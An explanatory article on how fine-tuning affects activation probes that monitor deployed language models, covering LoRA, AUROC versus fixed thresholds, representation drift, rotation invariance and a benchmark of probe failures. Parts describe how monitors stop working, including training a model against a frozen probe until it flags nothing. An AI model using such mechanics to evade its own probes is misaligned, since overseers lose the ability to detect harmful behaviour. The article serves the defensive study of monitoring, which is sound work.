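# Task accuracy and probe preservation when fine-tuning language models

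## What does it mean to preserve task accuracy and to preserve a probe?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to improve the model at one kind of work, such as writing code, or to change its behavior, such as how readily it refuses a request. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property of a text, such as harmful intent, from the numbers the model computes while processing that text. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models. Fine-tuning changes the numbers that the probe reads, so a developer can end up with a model that does its new task well and a probe that no longer works. One explanation is that improving the model at the task inherently conflicts with preserving the probe. Another is that the probe was trained on the original model and the developer has not updated it.

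### Fine-tuning, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by large tables of numbers called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which is expensive for a large model. A popular cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, a model with LoRA computes

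y = Wx + BAx.

W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B, two narrow matrices whose product has a low rank r. In the usual recipe, described in *BaLoRA* (2026), A starts with small random values and B starts at zero, so BA adds nothing to W until training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W and run the model with no extra computation. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 hold about 131,000 in total. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it could cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

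LoRA can change a model's activations even though the original weights stay fixed. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Probes usually read activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. When LoRA changes what one layer adds, every later layer receives a different sum.

A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score,

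z = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose that h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and b is 0.2. The score is then 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. If the developer has set the alarm threshold at 1.0, the probe raises an alarm. Real activations have thousands of entries, and a real probe must also settle which tokens to read: some designs use only the last token of a prompt, and others average over all of them. To find w and b, the developer runs the model over examples with known labels and fits the values that best separate the two classes.

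Two common measures of a probe's performance, AUROC and the operating point, can lead to different conclusions. For example, a probe might score three harmful prompts at 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and three benign ones at 0.6, −0.2 and −0.9. The AUROC, which some papers call AUC, is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The operating point is the threshold in use and the error rates that follow from it. At a threshold of 1.0, this probe detects two of the three harmful prompts and raises no false alarms.

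### Why developers want a probe to last

Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. A separate safety classifier has to process every conversation again, and using the smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds roughly 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so it adds only its own arithmetic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to detect attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons and compared them with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The researchers assume an overhead of 0.1% for the cheapest probes, but call this figure illustrative because the true one depends on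 confidential details of the model. They did not test the probes against attackers deliberately trying to evade them.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (NeurIPS 2025), trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B with synthetic examples, then evaluated them on very different material, including medical dialogues. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models that use about a million times as much computation for the same task. But with the false-alarm rate held to 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss more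 than half of the cases it is meant to detect when few false alarms are allowed.

The false-alarm rate matters so much because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms against at most 100 true ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore graded their classifiers with a version of AUROC that concentrates on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. Developers also tend to use a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious cases to a slower but better classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial, its linear probe passed about 5.5% of production traffic to a second classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that its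 findings informed the probes now in user-facing versions of Gemini.

All of these systems fit a probe to one particular model, but deployed models keep changing. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, lists the routine changes: developers compress models by storing their weights at lower precision, attach LoRA adapters, or merge those adapters into the weights. They often leave the probe unchanged. Let φ(x) and φ′(x) be the activations that the original and updated models compute for the same input x. Duan's persistence question is whether a probe trained on φ remains accurate when it receives φ′.

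The developer could train a new probe after each update, but that requires labelled examples, a new threshold and another round of testing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a training set of about 70,000 prompts. The monitor's operator may also have no control over the update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) assumes an operator who does not know when the next version will arrive and receives no new labels when it does. A probe that keeps working without retraining is very useful to such an operator.

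### Two senses of task accuracy

"The model kept its accuracy" can mean that it learned the new task, or that it retained what it could do before. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measures the two separately. It trains Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, then plots performance on the new skill against the average score on three general tests of common sense and reasoning. For code, the new skill is measured by a set of programming problems called HumanEval. With instruction data for code, LoRA at rank 256 came close to full fine-tuning on the new skill while forgetting less. With instruction data for mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) plots the same two quantities, which it calls target-domain and source-domain accuracy, and adjusts the balance between them by varying the strength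 of a penalty on changing the model.

Safety papers often report retention alone. For example, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) aims to make models less harmful or more honest through fine-tuning. It defines "utility" as the average of three general tests (of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following) relative to the model before fine-tuning, and chooses among versions that keep at least 95% of that level. This is a reasonable safeguard, but on its own it cannot reveal a conflict with preserving the probe, because a model that is never fine-tuned keeps both its abilities and its probe. A conflict becomes possible only when the model also has to gain something.

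### Three senses of probe preservation

Probe preservation can mean three different things. The strictest claim is that *alarms* are preserved, meaning that a frozen probe (one trained before fine-tuning and applied unchanged afterwards) still has about the false-alarm and detection rates that the developer chose. A looser claim is that *ranking* is preserved, meaning that the frozen probe still scores harmful examples above benign ones, even if the scores have shifted. The loosest is that *readability* is preserved, meaning that a refit probe (one trained afresh with labels on the fine-tuned model's activations) can still detect the property.

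The six prompts from earlier show that a probe's alarms can change while its ranking of prompts stays the same. Suppose that fine-tuning adds 1.5 to every score. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But the benign scores are now 2.1, 1.3 and 0.6, so a threshold of 1.0 produces two false alarms instead of none. If fine-tuning had instead lowered every score by 1.5, the probe would have flagged nothing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) draws the same distinction: AUROC depends on the order of the scores, while accuracy at a fixed threshold also depends on their location. Shire and Kim observed this effect in public models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the models. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18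 main comparisons.

An old probe can stop ranking examples correctly while the property it measures stays readable. This happens when fine-tuning moves the property to a different direction in the activations, so that the old weights w point the wrong way but a new set would work. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks a frozen probe and a probe refit at each checkpoint through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refit probe's fell only to 0.792. The paper warns against dividing the frozen probe's loss of 0.150 into 0.072 of destroyed information and 0.078 of movement, because the gap between the two probes shows a growing mismatch with the old probe but does not separate rotation from loss. A linear refit can also fail where a more flexible probe would succeed.

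If the frozen probe still ranks well, the property must be readable, because the frozen probe is one of the linear probes that refitting could have found. But a property can be readable even if the frozen probe no longer ranks well, and good ranking does not guarantee correct alarms, as with the shifted scores. Which claim matters depends on what the operator can do after an update. An operator who can change nothing needs the alarms to hold. One with a stock of benign prompts can reset the threshold and needs only good ranking, while one with fresh labels can refit the probe and needs only readability.

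### The tradeoff as a frontier

These distinctions allow an exact definition of a tradeoff. Each model that a developer could reach from one original model, with the available data, training methods and computing budget, is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on the new task, and the vertical axis shows a measure of probe preservation. The frontier consists of the models that no other reachable model beats on one axis without doing worse on the other. The original model is at the upper left because its probe works but it has not learned the task. The main question is whether any reachable model is at the upper right, with both high task accuracy and a well-preserved probe.

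In symbols, let A(M) be the task accuracy of a model M and P(M) its probe score, and let a and p be the lowest values the developer would accept. The corner is empty if no reachable M has both A(M) ≥ a and P(M) ≥ p. An intrinsic tradeoff is a conflict that remains however the probe is fitted, so P(M) has to be the score of the best available probe on M. For linear probes graded by AUROC, that is

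P_refit(M) = the maximum, over all w and b, of AUROC(w·h + b),

with h taken from M. A study that keeps the old probe measures something smaller, P_frozen(M), in which w and b retain their values from before fine-tuning. Since those values are among the candidates in the maximum, P_frozen(M) can never exceed P_refit(M), apart from noise when labels are few. Exchanging a frozen probe for a refit one can therefore raise points on the plot but not lower them. A corner that is empty with refit probes is also empty with frozen ones, whereas a corner that is empty with frozen probes may fill up after refitting.

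This choice can determine whether a fine-tuned model counts as having preserved its probe. In the coding example, suppose the developer is content with what the model has learned and wants a probe score of at least 0.75. The final checkpoint fails with the frozen probe, at 0.714, but passes with the refit one, at 0.792. If the developer requires 0.80, it fails with both. Similarly, the worst update in Shire and Kim's measurements passes easily if the vertical axis is AUROC but fails badly if the axis is the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

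Under this definition, one model that meets both standards is enough to refute an intrinsic tradeoff for that task, that property and those standards. A dozen training runs that all fail to produce such a model are much weaker evidence for a tradeoff, because another method might have succeeded. For example, a developer might add a KL anchor, a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original.

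There are two competing explanations for a tradeoff between task accuracy and probe preservation. The first is that the tradeoff is intrinsic, because learning the task overwrites or discards something the model needs to represent the property. This might happen because the task and the property depend on the same directions in the activations, or because training rewards the model for ignoring the distinction that the probe reads. If this explanation is right, the scores of refitted probes should fall as task accuracy rises, whatever the training method. The second is that the tradeoff is a measurement artefact, because fine-tuning moves the activations and the old probe's score drops as a result. If so, refitting the probe should restore the score. Realignment should also restore it. This method uses paired activations from the old and new models to fit a map, without labels, from the new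 model's activations to the old coordinates, where the frozen probe can read them. A partial recovery, such as to 0.792 when the original score was 0.864, does not fit neatly with either explanation.

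## How can a probe stop working while the model keeps the information?

An imaginary model whose activations have only two entries can show how a probe fails while the property it reads remains intact. In this model, activations from harmful prompts are scattered around (2, 0) and those from benign prompts around (−2, 0). Both clouds are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction. The probe has weights w = (1, 0) and constant b = 0, so its score is the first coordinate, and it raises an alarm when the score is above 0.

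This probe works very well, with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The difference between their scores has mean 4 and variance 2, so this probability is Φ(4/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The probe detects Φ(2), or 97.7%, of the harmful prompts and raises false alarms on 2.3% of the benign ones.

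### Drift and loss in two dimensions

Suppose fine-tuning moves every activation by (−3, 0). The clouds keep their shapes and the distance between them, so the frozen probe's AUROC stays at 0.998. But the harmful activations now centre on (−1, 0), which is on the benign side of the threshold, and the detection rate falls from 0.977 to 0.159. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −3 would restore the detection rate to 0.977.

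Now suppose that fine-tuning rotates every activation about the origin by an angle θ. The centres are then only 2cos θ away from zero along the first coordinate, and the frozen probe's AUROC is Φ(2√2·cos θ). The AUROC is still 0.993 at 30 degrees, but it drops to 0.921 at 60 degrees and to 0.5 at 90 degrees, where both clouds are centred on zero along that coordinate. A refit probe scores 0.998 at every angle, because rotation doesn't change the distance between the clouds and the new weights can point along the new line between them.

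Refitting does not always help. If the centres move in to (0.25, 0) and (−0.25, 0) while the variance stays at 1, the clouds overlap almost entirely. Both the frozen probe and the best refit probe then have an AUROC of Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638. The line joining the centres is the best direction for separating two round clouds of equal size, and the frozen probe already uses this direction. A curved boundary would do no better.

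| Change to the activations | Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC | Detection at threshold 0 | False alarms at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| Shift by (−3, 0) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.159 | below 0.001 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 0.921 | 0.998 | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Centres shrink to ±0.25 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.599 | 0.401 |

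The shift and the rotations are representation drift, meaning that the property has moved but a suitable probe can still read it. Shrinking the centres is information loss. The distance that activations move does not distinguish drift from information loss, since each activation moves only 1.75 units in the shrinking example, compared with 3 in the shift. The difference is in direction, because shrinking moves harmful activations left and benign ones right, whereas the shift moves both classes the same way.

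*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a real example of this shift. When the researchers fine-tuned a model against a frozen probe, the mean scores of harmful and benign completions both fell. Eventually the harmful mean crossed the fixed boundary and the probe flagged nothing, although the two classes remained separable. In runs that updated or retrained the probe during fine-tuning, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. These experiments trained the model directly against the probe, so they are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. But Shire and Kim found a similar pattern in updates unrelated to their probes. Refitting changed the AUROC by a median of at most 0.01, even though the frozen threshold's false-alarm rate was off target.

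### The rule for transformed probes

Shifts and rotations are both affine maps, which have the form

h′ = Ah + c,

where A is a matrix and c is a constant vector. If A is invertible, so that h can be recovered from h′, there is always a linear probe on the new activations that reads exactly what the old one read. Its weights and constant are

w′ = A^(−T)w and b′ = b − w′·c,

where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A. Substituting these into the new score gives w′·(Ah + c) + b − w′·c. The two terms with c cancel, and the inverse cancels A, leaving w·h + b. Every input gets its old score, so the AUROC, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are all what they were before. For the shift by (−3, 0), the rule leaves the weights alone and sets b′ to 3. For a rotation, A^(−T) equals A, so the weights simply turn with the activations.

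The inverse transpose matters when the map also stretches or shears. Suppose h′ = (h₁ + h₂, h₂). The rule gives w′ = (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate and recovers h₁. Applying A itself to the weights would leave them at (1, 0), and the probe would read h₁ + h₂, with an AUROC of 0.977. Real drift seems to include changes of this kind. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that an affine map could fully undo the drift from continued training, while a rotation alone undid only about half of it.

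*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a rule for adapting a probe of any shape to changed activations. If a map g carries old activations to new ones, the matching probe is f′ = f∘g⁻¹, which maps a new activation back and applies the old probe. Realignment does the same with a map estimated from data. A linear probe stays linear under this rule, but some restricted probes do not keep their form. When Lee and Kondor applied the rule to a probe with squared and product terms under 20 random affine maps, its scores changed by at most about one part in a hundred billion. They then restricted the probe to the 50 terms that mattered most in the original coordinates. In the new coordinates, the best probe using those 50 terms did far worse than always predicting the average. A probe that reads only a few hand-picked neurons is probably vulnerable to drift for the same reason.

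A map can be invertible in theory but hard to undo in practice. If it shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000, the rule makes the probe's weight in that direction 1,000 times larger. But a deployed model stores activations at limited precision, and the larger weight magnifies the rounding errors along with the signal. A probe refit on few labels would also struggle to find such an extreme weight. Severe enough drift is therefore hard to tell apart from loss of the information.

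### Rotating a model without changing its answers

The rule adapts the probe to the model, but one can also adapt the model to the probe without changing any of the model's answers. This bears directly on whether keeping a frozen probe working can conflict with task accuracy.

This is possible because of how transformers normalise their activations. Many open models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm before each block of computation. RMSNorm divides an activation by its length, up to a constant, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. A developer can fold those scales into the next weight matrix, which leaves only the division by length. Since a rotation does not change lengths, rotating an activation and then normalising it gives the same result as normalising it and then rotating it.

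Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) extend this observation to the whole network in *SliceGPT*. They multiply the embedding table by any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection), so that every token enters the residual stream already rotated. They also multiply the matrices that write to the residual stream by Q, so that each attention or feed-forward block adds its output in the rotated coordinates. They apply the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from the residual stream, including the output head, so that each block cancels the rotation before it computes anything. The residual stream then holds Qh instead of h at every layer, but the queries, keys, values and output scores are identical to those of the original model.

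Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They chose rotations that rank the coordinates by how much of the activations each one carries, then deleted the lowest-ranked ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the same invariance with the learned scales written out, and warns that such changes can generally go undetected because the outputs stay the same. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically, to about 14 decimal places, that counter-rotating the weights cancels the rotation, and shows that rotating the activations without adjusting the weights changes the model's function.

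Folding in the scales is also essential, because otherwise a rotation mixes coordinates that the model multiplies by different amounts, and the cancellation fails. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that the only orthogonal changes still allowed without folding are reordering the coordinates and reversing their signs, provided that no two coordinates share the same scales throughout the network. Sweeney found no such pair in five public checkpoints. Folding is harmless for most models, since it amounts to setting every scale to 1. A model that uses one table for both its embeddings and its output head would first need a separate copy for each.

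Even these limited changes can break a component fitted to the old coordinates. Sweeney took a LoRA adapter that gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 94.5% accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences, then reordered the base model's coordinates and reversed some of their signs. With both changes also applied to the adapter, accuracy was 94.4%. With only the reordering applied to the adapter, accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as with no adapter. Sweeney tested an adapter rather than a probe, but both depend on the model's coordinates in the same way.

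### Why a working refit probe implies a working frozen one

Consider a fine-tuned model on which the frozen probe, with weights w, no longer ranks well, but on which a refit probe with weights v does. Choose Q so that it carries the direction of v onto the direction of w. There is always such a matrix: a reflection in the plane halfway between the two directions will do. Now rotate the model by Q as Ashkboos and colleagues describe. Its activations become Qh′, and the frozen probe computes

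w·(Qh′) + b = (|w|/|v|)(v·h′) + b,

where |w| and |v| are the lengths of the two weight vectors. The right-hand side is the refit probe's reading multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. It puts all inputs in the same order as the refit probe, so the two have the same AUROC. The model's answers have not changed at all.

After a 90-degree rotation in the two-dimensional example, v is (0, 1) and w is (1, 0). The matrix Q swaps the two coordinates, which returns the harmful activations to (2, 0) and the frozen AUROC to 0.998.

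This argument is a deduction from the invariance theorem, and no experiment supports it. For every fine-tuned model M, there is a twin with the same task accuracy, A(M), whose frozen probe ranks as well as the best refit probe for M, so the twin's P_frozen equals P_refit(M). For a single probe, good frozen ranking and high task accuracy are therefore compatible wherever refitting works. If a set of training runs produces accurate models with readable properties but useless frozen probes, the cause is the particular models those runs reached.

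The twin has little practical use, because finding v requires labelled examples from the new model, and a developer who has those can deploy the refit probe instead. A rotation also can't restore a property that fine-tuning has weakened, because it preserves the distances between activations and so can't separate two overlapping clusters.

It also covers only one probe at a time. A rotation preserves angles, so it can restore several frozen probes at once only if their refit counterparts have the same angles between them. Suppose frozen probes for harmful intent and private data are at right angles, while their refit directions are only 60 degrees apart. The best rotation splits the error equally, leaving each probe 15 degrees from its refit direction. In the two-dimensional example, that error would lower the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.997, so small differences in angle may not matter. If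 the two refit directions coincided, each frozen probe would be 45 degrees off, with an AUROC of 0.977.

Placing the probes at different layers does not get around this restriction, because the embeddings, all the layers and the output head have to share one rotation (*ARO*, 2026). Ashkboos and colleagues gave each block its own rotation, but they had to change the architecture by inserting an extra matrix into the connection that carries the residual stream past the block.

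Thresholds are a more serious gap in the argument. After the shift by (−3, 0), the refit and frozen probes point in the same direction, so no rotation is needed under the argument, and the detection rate stays at 0.159. Multiplying the whole residual stream by a positive number also leaves the outputs unchanged if the normalisation ignores scale. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) works out a version in which the multiplier differs from layer to layer, though this again needs an extra component that standard models lack. The paper also found that the equivalence held exactly only in 32-bit arithmetic, with errors of about 3% in a common 16-bit format. Rescaling could repair some thresholds, but not this one, because multiplying a negative score by a positive number never lifts it above 0.

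The original model and its twin have the same outputs, so any loss that depends only on outputs, including a KL anchor, is equal for both. Training starts from the original weights and may well stay close to them rather than reach the twin, but such a loss does not reward the model for keeping a property where the frozen probe can detect it.

### What identical answers imply about the activations

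The rotation argument starts with one model and constructs another that gives the same answers. Lee and Kondor instead start with two models that give identical output scores on every input, and ask how their activations must be related. At the final layer, just before the output head, an invertible linear map relates them, provided that the activations span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank. If the head has bias terms, the map is affine. The rule for transformed probes therefore applies, and a linear probe that works at the final layer of one model has an exact equivalent in the other.

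This result supplements the rotation argument. It implies that fine-tuning cannot destroy a linearly readable property at the final layer without changing the output scores on some input. But fine-tuning is supposed to change outputs, and two models with equal accuracy on a test can have very different scores. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relation between the models' final-layer representations, with an error that depends on how evenly the output matrix weights different directions. They caution that the relation need not be affine in the middle layers, where most probes are applied. There, two models could in principle agree on every answer and still differ in what a linear probe can detect.

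### Why training moves activations at all

Fine-tuning disturbs a model's activations even if the model can learn the task while leaving a frozen probe's direction in place. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives an influential explanation from image classification. It studies a simple model that computes v·(Bx), where the matrix B turns an input x into features and the head v turns the features into an answer. Fine-tuning adjusts both at once. The features change because the head is wrong at the start, and training corrects the error partly by changing the head and partly by changing the features.

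Fine-tuning changes the features more for some inputs than for others. Each row of the gradient with respect to B is a linear combination of the training inputs, so an input orthogonal to all of them keeps exactly the same features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

For example, suppose the model has a single feature, with B = (1, 1), and the head starts at 1. The correct answer for any input is twice the sum of its two coordinates, but the training data contain only the input (1, 0), with the answer 2. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the head and the first entry of B grow together until each is √2, or about 1.41. The model then answers the training input correctly, but the second entry of B is still 1, so the input (0, 1) gets the answer 1.41 instead of 2. Both inputs had the feature value 1 before training, but afterwards they have 1.41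 and 1, respectively. No function of the old feature could produce both new values, so this drift can't be described by one affine map from old activations to new ones.

If training had adjusted only the head, the head would have reached 2, both answers would have been right, and the features would not have changed. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. Across their image benchmarks, this two-step method averaged 85.7% accuracy on data like the training set, compared with 85.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar data, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 59.3%.

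They also measured how far the features moved. In one benchmark, the network learned to classify animals from some varieties, such as black bears, and was then tested on others, such as polar bears. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved further, as predicted, but the difference was much smaller than in the idealised model, where the features of some inputs do not move at all. The two-step method moved both sets about one-twentieth as far, so at least in these networks, most of the movement was unnecessary for learning the task.

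This mechanism probably has a weaker effect in a language model. In Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the damage depends on how wrong the head is at the start, and they attached a new, randomly initialised head to their networks. A developer who fine-tunes a language model to write code or follow instructions normally keeps the existing output head. Still, the layers above a probe act as a kind of head for the layers below it, and fine-tuning changes both sets of layers together.

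Movement that differs between inputs can also help a probe. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) tracked clusters of activations in an older family of language models as they learned tasks such as labelling parts of speech. Clusters with different labels moved in different directions and by different distances. This mostly pushed them apart, which made the labels easier to separate, and largely preserved their relative positions. But the models were being trained to predict those labels. Training a model to write code does not similarly reward it for separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

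In more recent language models, fine-tuning can change activations in much the same way across unrelated texts. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 12B for several tasks, including one in which the model learns to prefer risky or safe options. They restricted each adapter to one layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. A fixed vector extracted from an adapter could also reproduce some of what the adapter had taught the model, although less reliably. The researchers chose tasks known for unusually broad generalisation, so other kinds of fine-tuning may produce less uniform changes.

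If an adapter adds the same vector s to every activation, every score at that layer changes by w·s. The ranking stays the same and only the threshold stops working, although later layers can turn the shift into something more complicated. The ranking can also change if the adapter moves all activations in the same direction but moves some further than others. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that it adds nothing to harmful activations and (3.5, 0) to benign ones. The gap between the centres falls from 4 to 0.5, and the AUROC falls to 0.638 even after refitting, the same value as when the centres shrank. Whether the property survives therefore depends less on how far fine-tuning moves the activations than on whether it moves harmful and benign ones together.

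## How often does ordinary fine-tuning break a frozen probe?

In the most systematic measurement, Duan trained probes on two models, updated the models in twelve routine ways, and retested the unchanged probes. More than 40% of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning, while almost none did after compression. Other researchers have found that frozen probes lose hardly any performance even after much heavier training. The results seem to differ at least partly because the probes detect different properties.

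### Duan's benchmark

Duan trained probes for four properties on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the privacy probe detects personal information in a text. The refusal-compliance probe separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, using the XSTest test set. Duan trained the high-stakes probe on synthetic prompts built on matched templates. Each probe reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on different subsets of the training data.

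Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on safety and refusals, and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model, here with safety data. Two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five versions make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them, because three of the quantized models did not exist for Gemma.

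Duan set the criteria for damage before the full run. A *big drop* is an AUROC loss of at least 0.05, and an *operational failure* is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Every probe in the completed cells started at an AUROC of 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
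| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast held at every cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, with the big-drop rate below 7% for quantization as a whole and above 35% for each kind of LoRA. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what a model computes, which also leaves its activations nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning is not. In separate tests, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also found that ordinary probes deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals, but that quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

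Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference. Only three of the 720 matched pairs had a big drop in one version but not the other, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the developer runs the adapter. The higher rate for QLoRA (54%, compared with 43% for LoRA) may partly reflect the training data, because Duan trained the QLoRA adapters only on safety data, whereas the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data.

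These percentages are also less precise than 720 cells would suggest, because all the LoRA cells come from six adapters, three for each model, and cells that share an adapter tend to succeed or fail together. Duan's 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the cells as independent, so it is too narrow as an estimate for LoRA adapters in general. As a check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. This rules out a single unusual adapter as the explanation, but the variation is not small compared with the median loss of 0.037.

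### Some probes break far more often than others

The results differ more between properties than between kinds of LoRA. Duan's big-drop rates for each probe include the quantized models, which make up a third of the cells but account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. The fine-tuning column below excludes the quantized models and is calculated from Duan's totals. Its ranges cover every possible split of those 16 drops among the three probes that could have had them.

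| Probe | Median starting AUROC | Median change | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Operational failures, all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 31% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

Fine-tuning therefore caused a big drop in more than four-fifths of the privacy cells but in at most about one-eighth of the refusal-compliance cells, so the overall LoRA rate of 43% is a poor estimate for either group.

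Part of this spread comes from the criteria. The privacy probe starts at 0.848 and has to lose only about 0.15 to count as an operational failure, while the refusal-compliance probe would have to lose 0.29. The amount of damage behind a 0.05 loss also depends on the starting point. For normally distributed scores, as in the two-dimensional example, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. A fall from 0.993 to 0.943 reduces d by about 35%, but a fall from 0.848 to 0.798 reduces it by only 19%, so the privacy probe can have a big drop after less damage. Even so, it is clearly the most fragile of the four. Its median loss corresponds to a reduction in d of about 31%, compared with 8% for refusal-compliance.

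Duan offers two explanations for the fragility of the privacy probe. First, the probe reads a narrow feature, the presence of particular personal details in otherwise similar text, which may lie in directions that carry little of the activations' variation and that training easily displaces. Second, some of the adapters trained the model on exactly this kind of text. The second explanation is incomplete, because in a smaller follow-up experiment the privacy probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including updates that used safety data. Training a behavior also does not necessarily break the probe most closely related to it, since the refusal-compliance probe held up well even though some adapters trained the model on refusals.

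AUROC can also understate the damage at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. The high-stakes probe had a median AUROC loss of only 0.014, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. This figure is noisy because each test set contained at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to only one or two prompts. Probes that read the model's responses may be more fragile than those that read prompts. In a check on 12 cells, the response probes lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes.

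A developer can partly predict which probes will fail. Duan trained statistical models to forecast how much a probe would degrade, using information available before the update, such as the probe's starting AUROC, its layer and the distance between the classes. For a kind of update missing from the training data, the rank correlation between forecast and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unfamiliar language model, the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, which was less than the margin Duan had set in advance. Forecasts like these could help a developer decide which probes to retest first, but they can't replace the tests.

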